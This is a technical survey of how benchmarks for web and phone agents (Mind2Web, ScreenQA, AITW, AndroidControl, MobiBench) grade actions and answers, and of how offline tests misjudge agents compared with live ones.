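On a web page, several elements can occupy the same spot. A button often contains a separate element for its text, and a click on either has the same effect. Deng and colleagues handle this with a rule that starts from the element the demonstrator chose:

1. Find the nearest clickable element, which may be the chosen element itself or one that contains it.
2. Accept that clickable element.
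3. Also accept every visible element inside it, provided it lies within the clickable element's box on the screen.

Mind2Web checked 100 cases in which the rule had found a different outer element from the one the demonstrator chose, and concluded that the rule worked. The rule does not cover equivalent elements elsewhere on the page, such as a second link to the same place.

### How the shortlist limits the score

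Deng and colleagues' agent, MindAct, uses a small ranking model to shortlist 50 elements on a page, and a larger model then chooses from them. MindAct can get a step right only if the right element is on that shortlist.

MindAct needs both models because the small model ranked the right element first at only 26.8% of steps on familiar websites, although its top 50 contained that element at 88.9%. The multiple-choice format also helped. Flan-T5-B, the smallest of the larger models, got 17.5% of steps right when it had to write out the element and 41.0% when it could choose from options.

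Flan-T5-XL was the largest model that Deng and colleagues trained. Dividing its element accuracy by the share of steps with the right element on the shortlist gives a rough estimate of how often it picked the right element when that element was available.

| | Familiar websites | Unfamiliar websites | Unfamiliar subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right element on the shortlist | 88.9% | 85.3% | 85.7% |
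| Flan-T5-XL chose the right element | 55.1% | 42.0% | 42.1% |
| Right choice when it was on the shortlist | about 62% | about 49% | about 49% |

The shortlist was nearly as good on unfamiliar websites as on familiar ones, so most of the decline in element accuracy came from the larger model's choices.

In the evaluation that *Beyond Self-Reflection* describes, a step scores zero on every metric, including operation F1, if no correct element is among the candidates. Operation F1 is also a weak measure because most operations are clicks. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) count the operations in most of Multimodal-Mind2Web's test steps and find that 80% to 83% are clicks. With MindAct's shortlist and the zero-score rule, an agent that always answered "click" would have an operation F1 of roughly 74% on familiar websites, compared with 75.7% for Flan-T5-XL.

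### Three test sets and the first results

Mind2Web has three test sets, which differ in what the agent could have seen during training:

- The *cross-task* set has 252 new tasks on websites that also appear in the training data.
- The *cross-website* set has 177 tasks on new websites, but in subjects that the training data covers (travel, shopping and entertainment).
- The *cross-domain* set has 912 tasks from two subjects, information and services, that are absent from the training data.

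Deng and colleagues write that they held out ten websites from each of the three remaining subjects for the cross-website set, but their totals suggest that the set has only ten altogether. They list 73 websites for training and another 73 for the cross-domain set, which makes 146, more than the 137 in the whole dataset. If the cross-website set has ten sites and the cross-domain set has the remaining 54, both sets average about 17 tasks per site, close to the limit of about 20. In that case, one unusually difficult website could lower the cross-website score by several points.

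The table shows Deng and colleagues' results. The first number in each cell is step success and the second is task success.

| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct with Flan-T5-B | 41.0% / 4.0% | 29.5% / 1.7% | 31.6% / 1.6% |
| MindAct with Flan-T5-L | 50.3% / 7.1% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 37.3% / 2.7% |
| MindAct with Flan-T5-XL | 52.0% / 5.2% | 38.9% / 5.1% | 39.6% / 2.9% |
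| MindAct with GPT-3.5 | 17.4% / 0.8% | 16.2% / 0.6% | 18.6% / 1.0% |
| MindAct with GPT-4 | 36.2% / 2.0% | 30.1% / 2.0% | 26.4% / 2.0% |

Flan-T5-L, the middle-sized model, completed about five more tasks than Flan-T5-XL on the cross-task set, but it had no lead on the other two sets. Flan-T5-XL completed about nine cross-website tasks and Flan-T5-L two. Over all three sets, Flan-T5-XL completed about 48 tasks and Flan-T5-L about 45. Flan-T5-XL's lead in step success is more reliable. The answers depend slightly on how MindAct groups the options, so Deng and colleagues repeated the test five times with different groupings. On the cross-task set, Flan-T5-XL averaged 51.9% and Flan-T5-L 49.9%, with a standard deviation below one point for both.

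GPT-4's results are not directly comparable with the others. To save money, the researchers tested it on only 50 tasks per set and gave it a shortlist of 10 elements instead of 50. Its 2.0% task success rate means it completed one task in each set. On the same 50 cross-task tasks, Flan-T5-XL got 47.9% of steps right, so its lead over GPT-4 was about 12 points rather than 16. GPT-4 had only three worked examples, while the Flan-T5 models were trained on 1,009 tasks.

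GPT-3.5 often rejected all the options and answered that the task could not be finished on the current page. Tasks usually cannot be, but the model only had to choose the next step.

### The dispute over nested elements

Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) argue in *ScribeAgent* that Mind2Web's grading underestimates their web agent, which they trained on recordings of people using business software and other websites, without any Mind2Web data. Inspecting its errors, they found that it often chose an element inside the reference element, such as the text within a button. They write that Mind2Web accepts only the outermost element, even though both do the same thing.

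This conflicts with Deng and colleagues' description, in which visible inner elements are acceptable. According to the dataset's page, *Multimodal Mind2Web*, the list of accepted elements includes only those left after Mind2Web's own cleaning of the web page. This may explain the disagreement, because Shen and colleagues processed the pages differently, and their agent may have chosen inner elements that the cleaning had removed from the list.

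They graded the agent again with more lenient rules. The table shows step success for ScribeAgent-Large, the bigger of their two models.

| Method | Grading | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MindAct's ranking | Original | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.2% |
| With MindAct's ranking | Inner elements accepted | 51.3% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Without the ranking | Original | 35.6% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
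| Without the ranking | Inner elements and matching labels accepted | 52.0% | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Accepting inner elements changed the first pair of scores by less than one point, but this does not show that the problem is small. In this method, the researchers replace the agent's choice with the first element on MindAct's ranked list that contains it, so most choices of an inner element are corrected before grading.

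The gains in the second pair are much larger, but they come from several changes at once. An element also counts as correct if it has the same type and text as the reference, anywhere on the page. This can accept the wrong element, since a page of search results may have twenty identical "Add to cart" buttons for different products. Shen and colleagues also turned the agent's clicks on text fields into typing actions. They do not report how much of the gain comes from inner elements alone.

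The typing problem helps explain why, under the original grading, ScribeAgent-Large with MindAct's ranking completed no tasks despite getting 51.2% of cross-task steps right. Flan-T5-XL completed 5.2% of the tasks with almost the same step success. ScribeAgent had learned to click a text field before typing in it, but Mind2Web's grading requires it to type immediately. A habit like this can make an agent fail nearly every task that involves typing, even if it gets most other steps right.

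ScribeAgent scored nearly the same on all three test sets, and GPT-3.5's scores were also close together, so the sets seem about equally difficult for a model with no Mind2Web training. The 12 to 13 points that Flan-T5-XL lost on unfamiliar websites and subjects in the 2023 results were therefore probably due to its lack of training on them rather than to harder tasks.

### What changed with screenshots

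Multimodal-Mind2Web pairs each page's HTML with a screenshot, so researchers no longer need to extract the images from about 300 GB of raw recordings. People checked that the screenshots in the three test sets had rendered correctly and that the elements were visible. These test sets are about a quarter smaller than the old ones.

| Test set | Tasks in Mind2Web | Tasks in Multimodal-Mind2Web | Steps in Multimodal-Mind2Web | Steps per task |
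|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | 177 | 1,339 | 7.6 |
| Cross-website | 177 | 142 | 1,019 | 7.2 |
| Cross-domain | 912 | 694 | 4,060 | 5.9 |

A score on the new version therefore covers a different set of tasks. The cross-domain tasks are also noticeably shorter than the others, so they should be easier to complete without an error.

Screenshots of whole pages can be very tall, so researchers must choose how much to show. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of 1,280 by 960 pixels that contains the target element at a random height. The agent therefore never has to scroll to find the element, which is part of the real task. Gan and colleagues use a similar window and draw numbered boxes around up to 64 elements, always including the right one. This prevents their agent from failing a step because a ranking model left out the target, which could happen with MindAct.

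The new set-ups also limit scores, but by less. Fan and colleagues count 363 of the 6,418 test steps as failures for every agent, because the screenshot is missing or no correct element is in view, so no agent can get more than about 94% of steps right. Gan and colleagues leave out 372 such steps in their main results but count them as failures when they compare their agents with published ones. Their larger model scores 48.1% on the cross-domain set without these steps and 45.6% when they count as failures, though a different way of averaging may account for some of the gap.

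Screenshots also change how nested elements affect grading. Fan and colleagues' agents answer with a point on the screen, and their choice of element is correct if the point lies inside an accepted one. A click on a button's text is also a click on the button, so it no longer matters which of the two the agent meant. Agents that choose numbered boxes can still pick one inside or around the right box. At 82% of test steps, Gan and colleagues found a larger candidate box that enclosed the right one.

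### Results since 2023

The table compares step success for several systems. Gan and colleagues collected the results for SeeAct (a 2024 agent built on GPT-4V) and Aguvis (a screenshot model with 7 billion parameters) from published figures.

| System | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct with Flan-T5-XL (HTML, original test) | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
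| Aguvis 7B | 60.4% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gan and colleagues' best system | 50.1% | 48.8% | 46.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 48.4% | 46.6% | 48.3% |
| GUI-R1-7B with Bel | 54.8% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The ranking is approximate because the systems saw different parts of the page and chose from different candidates. The clearest change since 2023 is that newer models lose much less on unfamiliar websites. Flan-T5-XL lost 13 points there, Aguvis lost about six and GUI-R1-7B lost about two. The table omits the strongest commercial models of 2026, so it does not show the best score possible today.

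Zhang, Fu and colleagues report a single score of 59.3% for their 7-billion-parameter model and call it the best result, but they do not specify the test set. That score is higher than Aguvis's average of 57.2% over the three test sets but lower than its cross-task score of 60.4%. *BrowserForge* (2026), which describes a way to collect training data in many browsers at once, reports that training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average from 40.0% to 45.1%, with gains on all three test sets. The training also improved the model's results on Online-Mind2Web, a live test.

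Using their method, Bel, Fan and colleagues found that models often propose the right action without choosing it. For each step, they collected GUI-R1-7B's first choice and eight random alternatives. A second model looked at each proposal, with any click drawn on the screenshot, and estimated the probability that it was right. Bel replaced the first choice only if its estimate was low and another proposal scored clearly higher. This raised GUI-R1-7B's average step success from 47.8% to 53.5% without further training. At least one of the nine proposals was right at 68.1% of steps, so a more accurate second model could have added up to 14.6 points.

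An average over all steps also hides large differences between operations. On the cross-website set, Gan and colleagues' smaller model got 45.8% of clicks right but only 24.2% of typing steps and 14.8% of menu selections. They then added a component that picks the action, element and text from lists when its confidence is high enough. Success rose to 39.8% on menu selections and 33.3% on typing. Overall step success rose only from 40.9% to 44.0%, because four in five steps are clicks and their success rate hardly changed.

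Few of these papers report task success. The highest among the earlier results that Shen and colleagues collected is 10.3%, for HTML-T5-XL on the cross-task set. That model was trained on Mind2Web and got 57.8% of the steps right. Newer models with similar step success may complete a similar share of tasks, but this is not certain, because ScribeAgent's task success was zero.

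## How ScreenQA grades answers about a screenshot

ScreenQA grades the text of a model's answer because its questions don't require actions that a tester could compare with a recording. A short answer counts as exactly right if it matches any of several accepted phrasings, and the best models of 2024 did this on about 91% of questions. A high score shows that a model can find information on a phone screen, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the model can operate the phone. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost the same ScreenQA score, yet GPT-4o completed 34.5% of tasks in a live Android test and Gemini completed 22.8%.

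### Four tasks and their metrics

Hsiao and colleagues define four tasks that differ in the form of the answer. One question is "What is the birth date of the user?", and the screenshot shows the date in three separate elements.

| Task | Example of a correct answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | January 1, 1999 | Exact match; F1 over words |
| Full sentence | The birth date is January 1, 1999. | ROUGE |
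| List of elements | "1999", "January", "1" | Exact match and F1 over elements |
| List with boxes | The same list, with the position of each element | F1 over boxes; exact match and F1 over elements whose box and text both match |

F1 over words is calculated like Mind2Web's operation F1, and F1 over elements applies the same formula to whole elements. If the correct elements are "January", "1" and "1999" and a model lists only the first two, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8.

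ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps. All three can give a high score to a fluent sentence with the wrong fact. "The birth date is January 2, 1999" shares six of its seven words with the correct sentence, so its ROUGE-1 is 86%.

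Most questions have several accepted answers. The grader compares the model's answer with each of them, keeps the best result, and averages these results over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, m(A_i, G_{i,j}),$$

where $A_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $G_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th accepted answer, and $m$ is the metric.

### A date under exact match and F1

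ScreenQA cleans short answers before comparing them, using the same method as SQuAD, an older set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles. SQuAD's standard script lowercases the text and deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". For the birth date, the accepted short answers are "1/1/1999", "January 1, 1999", "January 1st, 1999" and "1 January 1999" with or without a comma. The table shows how some possible answers would score.

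| Model's answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1999 | Yes | 1 | 100% |
| 1999, January 1 | Yes | 0 | 100% |
| The birth date is January 1, 1999 | Yes | 0 | 67% |
| 01/01/1999 | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| January 1999 | Incomplete | 0 | 80% |
| January 2, 1999 | No | 0 | 67% |

The full sentence has six words after the script deletes "the". Three of them are in the accepted answer, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 67%. The wrong date gets two of three words right, which also gives 67%. F1 therefore gives the correct but wordy answer the same score as the wrong one, and exact match rejects both. "01/01/1999" scores zero because it becomes the single word "01011999", which isn't on the list.

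Deleting punctuation can also make a wrong answer match the correct one. "1/11/2024" and "11/1/2024" both become "1112024", and "$1.50" and "$150" both become "150". If ScreenQA uses SQuAD's script unchanged, it would accept these mistakes, though models probably don't make them often.

### Where the accepted answers come from

Most validation and test questions have answers from three annotators, and each training question has an answer from one. Nobody answered a question they had written. The annotators marked the elements containing the answer and wrote a full-sentence answer, but they did not write the short answers.

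For those, Hsiao and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the question, the text of the marked elements and the full sentence, and asked it to list ways of rephrasing the answer as briefly as possible. They wanted to avoid penalising a model for its choice of date format, or for answering "disabled" where the screen shows "off". They checked the lists with simple automatic rules and reviewed random samples, so some bad variants may remain. One worked example in PaLM 2's instructions accepts both "34 seconds" and "34 minutes" for a rest interval that the screen shows as "00:34".

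ScreenQA reports full agreement between annotators on 97.9% of validation and test questions, but it defines agreement loosely. Two annotators agree if they marked the same elements, wrote the same sentence, or ended up with the same wording of the question, which they were allowed to correct. They could therefore give different answers and still count as agreeing, so the 97.9% doesn't measure how often people gave the same answer. For the question "What other applications can be used?", for example, ScreenQA accepts both "Android Beam and Bluetooth" and a longer list that includes Facebook. This leniency is reasonable when the question itself is vague.

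### Why the box threshold is so low

In the task with boxes, a predicted box matches a reference box if their *intersection over union* is above 0.1. This is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have a value of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have a value of 0.

The threshold is low because the reference boxes include both loose ones from the view hierarchy and tight ones that annotators drew by hand. If one annotator selects a settings row of 1,000 by 100 pixels and another draws a box of 200 by 60 pixels around the word "off" inside it, both are right, but the intersection over union is 12,000/100,000, or 0.12. At a threshold of 0.5, common in object detection tests, the two boxes would count as different elements.

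A badly placed box can still pass. If a predicted box is the same size as the reference box but covers only a fifth of it, their intersection over union is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. A tap in the middle of that predicted box could miss the element. Exact match and element F1 catch some of these errors because they also require the right text, but a high box score is still weak evidence that a model could tap accurately.

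### Questions that the screen cannot answer

For nearly 10% of the questions, at least one annotator judged that the screenshot does not contain the answer. Few such questions came up by chance, so Hsiao and colleagues picked about 5,000 more screenshots and asked annotators to write one question about each that was related to the screen but impossible to answer from it. One example is a question about the date of an app's version 1.3.1, which the screen doesn't show. No second annotator answered these added questions, so nobody would have noticed if the writer had overlooked an answer on the screen.

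When the screenshot doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is a fixed phrase meaning "no answer", or an empty list in the tasks that ask for elements. Some models give a plausible answer instead. When asked when an article was published, one model answered "18 / 20", which was the number of characters typed into a text field. Another question asked which applications could open the browser, and the model listed the apps for sharing content. An agent that does this might enter an invented date into a form when it should have scrolled down or opened another page.

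A model that always gave an answer could get at most slightly more than 90% of questions right. The published results don't include a separate score for unanswerable questions, so a model that scores 85% overall might answer almost all the answerable questions correctly but never identify an unanswerable one.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table shows Hsiao and colleagues' results for short answers. They trained some models further on ScreenQA and tested others as released.

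| Model | Trained further on ScreenQA | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenAI 5B | Yes | 90.7% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| PaliGemma 3B | Yes | 89.4% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 81.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No | 80.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 77.8% | 86.6% |

Training raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's exact match score by ten points, but some of this gain may come from learning the expected wording rather than from reading screenshots better. PaLM 2 wrote the short answers for both training and testing, so a model trained on them learns phrasings that are likely to match the test answers. Wording may also explain why GPT-4o trails Gemini 1.5 Pro by 3.6 points on exact match but by only 0.6 on F1.

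Small differences between untrained models are not very reliable either. In an earlier version of the paper, Gemini 1.5 Flash's exact match score is 74.6%, six points lower than in the later version, while GPT-4o's score is the same in both.

Raising the image resolution from 224 by 224 pixels, the size Auto-UI used on AITZ, to 448 by 448 increased PaliGemma's exact match from 77.5% to 88.3%. Doubling the width and height again added only about one percentage point.

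Later papers report higher scores for models as released, but they often leave out the metric. *UI-TARS* (2025), which introduced the agents of that name, reports 88.6 on short answers for UI-TARS-72B. H Company's *Holo models*, an overview of the company's models for operating computers, lists 91.9 for Holo1.5-72B and 87.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. Neither source specifies whether these scores are exact match or F1. Holo1.5-72B's 91.9 is higher than ScreenAI's 90.7% if it is exact match, but almost three points below ScreenAI's 94.6% if it is F1.

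The clearest progress is in small models. *StepX-Edge* (2026) presents a 0.9-billion-parameter model meant to run on the phone itself and reports an F1 of 88.8%. The smallest ScreenAI model, with 0.67 billion parameters, reached only 60.6% after training on ScreenQA. StepX-Edge also scored well above Qwen3.5-VL-0.8B (75.4%) and Qwen3-VL-2B (75.3%), two general models of similar or larger size that are newer than ScreenAI. None of these comparisons includes the strongest commercial models of 2026.

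ScreenQA may no longer distinguish well between good models. In H Company's tests, Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.0 with 3 billion parameters and 87.9 with 72 billion.

### What the questions leave out

Annotators had to avoid questions that required counting, calculation, comparison or logical reasoning. They could ask how many unread messages there were only if the app displayed the number. Hsiao and colleagues wanted to measure reading separately from reasoning, which they think depends mostly on the language model behind the system. About 84% of answers are in a single box, so a typical question requires finding one piece of text.

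A companion dataset covers some of what ScreenQA omits. According to Google Research's *ScreenQA datasets*, the page that hosts the data, ComplexQA has 11,781 questions that mostly involve counting, arithmetic or comparing different parts of a screen. A model generated them and people checked them. H Company reports scores for what appears to be the same set:

| Model | ScreenQA short answers | Complex questions |
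|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-72B | 91.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.0 | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0 | 75.7 |
| Holo1-3B | 78.3 | 53.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude Sonnet 4 score about the same on the simple questions but differ by more than five points on the complex ones. Some of the drop in scores from simple to complex questions may come from stricter grading, because each ComplexQA question has only one accepted answer.

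In both datasets, a model never has to scroll, follow an animation or remember an earlier screen. Hsiao and colleagues also acknowledge that ScreenQA lacks games and screens with photographs or video.

### Reading a screen and operating it

In *Holo1.5* (2025), the post announcing the models, H Company makes a good argument that agents need the skill ScreenQA tests, because answering questions about a screen helps an agent keep track of its situation and check whether an action worked. However, scores for the same models on ScreenQA and on the live test AndroidWorld are only loosely related.

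| Model | ScreenQA short answers | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 91.0 | 32.7% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 88.6 | 46.6% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 87.9 | 27.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 87.7 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 34.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.2 | 22.8% |

Holo1.5-7B has the highest ScreenQA score of the six but comes fourth on AndroidWorld. The two UI-TARS models differ by less than one point on ScreenQA but by almost 14 points in tasks completed on AndroidWorld. Within the UI-TARS and Holo1.5 families, the model with the higher ScreenQA score also does better on AndroidWorld, but it is also the larger model and may have other advantages.

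The numbers come from two sources that may have used different grading for ScreenQA, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given numbered screenshots to help them on AndroidWorld. The table also contains only models that read screens fairly well. A model that misread half of its screens would almost certainly be a worse agent, so a low ScreenQA score may be more informative than a high one.

Grounding, the ability to locate the right element on a screen, appears to be much of what models that read well still lack. *UI-TARS* lists GPT-4o as choosing the right element at only 5.7% of steps in Multimodal-Mind2Web's cross-task set. This rose to 57.6% when GPT-4o decided what to do and a separate model, Aria-UI, located the element. GPT-4o's reading ability was presumably the same in both tests.

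ScreenQA's own results point the same way. Without further training, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave an exactly matching short answer to 80.6% of questions, but its F1 for boxes was only 33.3%. Training raised the box score to 92.4%, so the model may simply not have known how to write coordinates in the expected form. (One table in the paper has the column headings for this task in the wrong order, and the 33.3% appears there as an exact match.)

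Newer models can also be good at one skill and weak at the other. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (2026) tested agents on apps where the content keeps moving, and found that carrying out actions and understanding content behaved as independent abilities. Qwen-3.6-Plus acted precisely but was relatively weak at understanding, while Kimi-K2.5 showed the opposite pattern.

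## How offline tests misjudge agents

Offline tests can make an agent look worse or better than it is. They mark an action wrong if it differs from the recording, even when it would have worked, and some of the recordings are themselves wrong. They also help the agent by showing it the correct next screen after every mistake. In one comparison, an agent had a success rate of 16.2% on an offline test that accepted a single path, but 32.3% when people reviewed its live attempts at the same tasks. Offline tests that accept several actions at each step are closer to human judgments on average, but they can still be very inaccurate for certain kinds of task.

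### Valid actions that count as mistakes

Rawles and colleagues checked AITW's grading by having people judge their agent's live attempts. The check covered only Google apps and an average of 86.5 episodes from each of four data splits. The judges usually reported a higher success rate than AITW's complete score, which requires every action to match the recording. Rawles and colleagues therefore call the complete score a lower bound, although AITW's loose matching rule can also raise it.

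The people in this check were also strict, failing an episode if the agent took even one wrong action. An agent that opened the wrong menu, went back and finished the task got no credit. With only about 87 episodes, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. Rawles and colleagues found that step accuracy tended to rise and fall with the human verdicts, especially on short tasks, but their evidence came from only four splits, one agent and one group of apps.

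Im and colleagues measured the problem more directly with MobiBench, their offline test of 508 phone tasks. For each recorded screen, they listed the actions that would move the task forward. Someone booking a flight, for example, might tap a search button, type the destination into a search bar or choose a shortcut. Each step had an average of 2.95 valid actions, and crowded screens had more.

The agent m3a, running on GPT-4.1, attempted 105 tasks from the live test AndroidWorld. Three people judged these live attempts and found a success rate of 32.3%. On an offline version of the same tasks, which accepted only the recorded action at each step, the agent scored 16.2%. The gap was much wider on tasks of 12 or more steps than on shorter ones. On these long tasks, the agent scored 0% offline and 24.5% with the human judges. Each extra step gives the agent another chance to differ from the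 recording.

An agent's score can also be ruined by a single action that it handles differently from the test. GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, got 61.3% of MobiBench's steps right but completed none of the tasks. When Im and colleagues ignored the actions that open the app and declare the task finished, the model completed 36.2% of the tasks. They suspect that its training data contained too few of these actions, since each occurs only once per task. A model that never declares a task finished would fail a live test too. But a model that taps an app's icon when the offline test requires a direct command to open the app could still succeed on a real phone.

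AndroidControl, a set of phone recordings from 2024, avoids some of these problems by treating certain actions as equivalent. Tapping an app's icon counts the same as using the command to open it, and tapping an on-screen Back button counts the same as using the phone's Back command. Twenty annotators spent a year recording AndroidControl's 15,283 tasks in 833 Android apps (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024, *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*).

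AndroidControl also gives a rough idea of how much the choice of path affects scores. Before each action, the annotators typed what they were about to do, such as "set the hours to 6". The best model got 71.5% of steps right when given only the overall task, and 86.6% when also given these notes. With the notes, the model has information about which of several valid steps the annotator chose, but it also no longer has to plan. Uncertainty about the path therefore probably explains only part of the 15-point gap.

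### How often a single-path test rejects a valid action

Im and colleagues write that a single-path test has "up to a 66% chance" of penalising a valid action. The number comes from $1 - 1/2.95$, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to choose any of the valid actions. Agents clearly don't choose this way. If they did, even an agent that never made a mistake would match every recorded action in a five-step task less than 0.5% of the time. Yet under single-path grading, the best GPT-4.1 agent passed 27.4% of MobiBench's tasks, which average 8.2 steps.

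Comparing an agent's scores under the two kinds of grading gives a better estimate. Let $r$ be the probability that a valid action is also the recorded one. For tasks of $n$ steps,

$$\text{single-path success} \approx \text{multi-path success} \times r^n,$$

so the share of valid actions that the single-path test rejects is

$$1 - r \approx 1 - \left(\frac{\text{single-path success}}{\text{multi-path success}}\right)^{1/n}.$$

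| Agent and tasks | Single-path success | Multi-path success | Average steps | Estimated share of valid actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m3a with GPT-4.1, 105 AndroidWorld tasks | 16.2% | 34.0% | 9.4 | 8% |
| Best GPT-4.1 agent, all 508 tasks | 27.4% | 42.7% | 8.2 | 5% |
| Best GPT-4.1 mini agent, all 508 tasks | 23.0% | 32.7% | 8.2 | 4% |

The true share is probably somewhat higher because agents mostly complete short tasks, so fewer steps must account for the same gap in success. If the completed tasks averaged five steps, the estimates would be between 7% and 14%.

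That is still far below 66%, probably because agents and human demonstrators tend to prefer the same obvious route. But even a small share of unfair penalties compounds over a task, so a test that rejects 8% of valid actions at each of nine steps cuts the measured success rate roughly in half.

### Recordings that are wrong

An agent can also lose points because the demonstrator made a mistake, as in the AITW episodes where the task involves Spotify's settings but the demonstrator never opens Spotify. Zhang and colleagues rejected 28% of the AITW episodes they checked for AITZ. That figure is not the share of individual steps that are wrong, because a rejected episode can contain many correct steps, as when a demonstrator does everything right but stops one step too early.

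Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, report similar problems in AndroidControl. They noticed that training a model on more data from the benchmark sometimes made it less accurate, so they looked for errors in the data. They ran three strong models and picked out the samples all three failed. A language model reviewed these samples and proposed corrections, and human experts checked a random selection of its proposals.

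In one sample, the agent has to find literature art in the Artsy app. The search results are already on the screen, but the reference action is a swipe to the left. In another, the agent has to look for a venison goulash recipe. The reference action is to type the text, although tapping the search bar first is just as reasonable.

Judging by Leung and colleagues' own figures, about 20% of AndroidControl is flawed, rather than the 30% they state. They report wrong reference actions in 37.6% of samples, unclear tasks in 24.1% and several valid actions in 8.1%. They describe these as shares of all AndroidControl samples, but the total is about 70%, which is impossible if only 30% of the dataset is flawed. The percentages may instead refer to the roughly 30% of samples that the three models failed. In that case, about 21% of AndroidControl is flawed, and about 11% has a wrong reference action.

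### What the AndroidControl corrections changed

In this audit's best-known result, Qwen3-VL-235B's score rose from 61.2% to 76.5% after Leung and colleagues made two changes. They first accepted any tap inside the right element instead of requiring a tap at the recorded point, and then corrected the flawed samples.

| Model | Original | With new tap grading | With corrected samples too |
|---|---|---|---|
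| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% |

(Leung and colleagues define this score as success on whole tasks, but it appears to be step accuracy. It is about as high as one would expect for single steps, given how often the models chose the right type of action and the right place.)

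For every model, most of the improvement came from the new tap grading. Li and colleagues, who created AndroidControl, had already accepted any tap inside the right element, so this result does not reveal a flaw in how they used it. Qwen3-VL-235B's gain may also have another cause, because its accuracy in choosing the type of action rose from 67.3% to 82.9% at the same stage, and a rule about where taps land should not affect that.

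Correcting the samples raised scores by only 3 to 6 points. Even this gain is hard to interpret, because Leung and colleagues reviewed only samples that strong models had failed. Their corrections could turn those models' failures into successes, but could not remove credit the models had received for matching a wrong reference action, because nobody reviewed those samples.

Some corrections may also have made the tasks easier. One original instruction was to get inspiration from literature artwork by a particular artist on DeviantArt. The new version is to explore the app's Daily Deviations section, which specifies where to look. Magma-R1, which gained the most from the corrections, is Leung and colleagues' own model, and they trained it on 2,400 samples from the corrected dataset.

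Leung and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that poor benchmark quality, rather than the models' limitations, was the main obstacle to using such agents in practice. If they corrected about 21% of the samples and Qwen3-VL-235B gained 4.8 points, the model passed fewer than a quarter of the corrected samples. Many of these samples must have been difficult as well as flawed, unless the corrections were poor.

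### Errors in the agent's favour

An offline test also doesn't show the consequences of a mistake, because the agent sees the next recorded screen whatever it did. An agent that makes one mistake in a ten-step task gets a step accuracy of 90%, whether or not it could have recovered.

Offline tests also give the agent a history of recorded actions that, as Li and colleagues point out, most likely worked. On a real phone, an action can fail because the screen has not finished updating or because the agent named an element that the system cannot find.

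Sometimes a recording reveals the correct action. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this risk in recordings of people using desktop computers. If the software saves an image at the moment of a click, the mouse pointer is already on the correct button, so a model could click wherever the pointer is. To avoid this, they use an image from before the pointer started moving.

Loose grading can also raise a score, as when AITW's rule accepts a tap on the wrong button. A random split can do the same, and Zhang and colleagues criticise AITW's for leaving the training and test data almost alike. This overlap makes wrong recordings especially misleading, because an agent can learn a mistake in training and get credit for repeating it in the test. For example, most demonstrators might not open Spotify when asked to check its settings.

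A random split can flatter a trained model even if few instructions repeat. Almost all of AndroidControl's tasks are distinct, but the version of PaLM 2 that Li and colleagues trained on the full training set did much better on randomly chosen test tasks than on unfamiliar ones:

| Test tasks | Trained on 5 episodes | Trained on 13,604 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 26.9% | 70.8% |
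| Apps absent from training | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| Tasks absent from training | 26.4% | 59.6% |
| App categories absent from training | 25.1% | 57.4% |

After training on only five episodes, the model scored about the same on all four sets, so the sets seem about equally hard. The gap of 11 to 13 points after full training must therefore come mostly from what the model learned about familiar apps and tasks. A user with an unusual app should expect performance closer to the lower scores.

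### Why researchers still use offline tests

Offline tests are much easier to build and faster to run than live ones. Im and colleagues count 17,458 lines of code in the programs that check AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or about 150 lines per task. Whoever writes a check must know how the app stores its data, and an app update can break the check. Someone with no programming experience can create an offline task by carrying it out while software records the screens. Im and colleagues also found live testing about five times slower than offline testing.

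Stored screens are also the same for every agent, which makes offline tests useful during development, when a team wants to know whether a small change to its model helped. In a live app, one agent might see an advertisement or a changed menu that another doesn't, and a researcher who repeats the test a year later may be testing a different version of the app.

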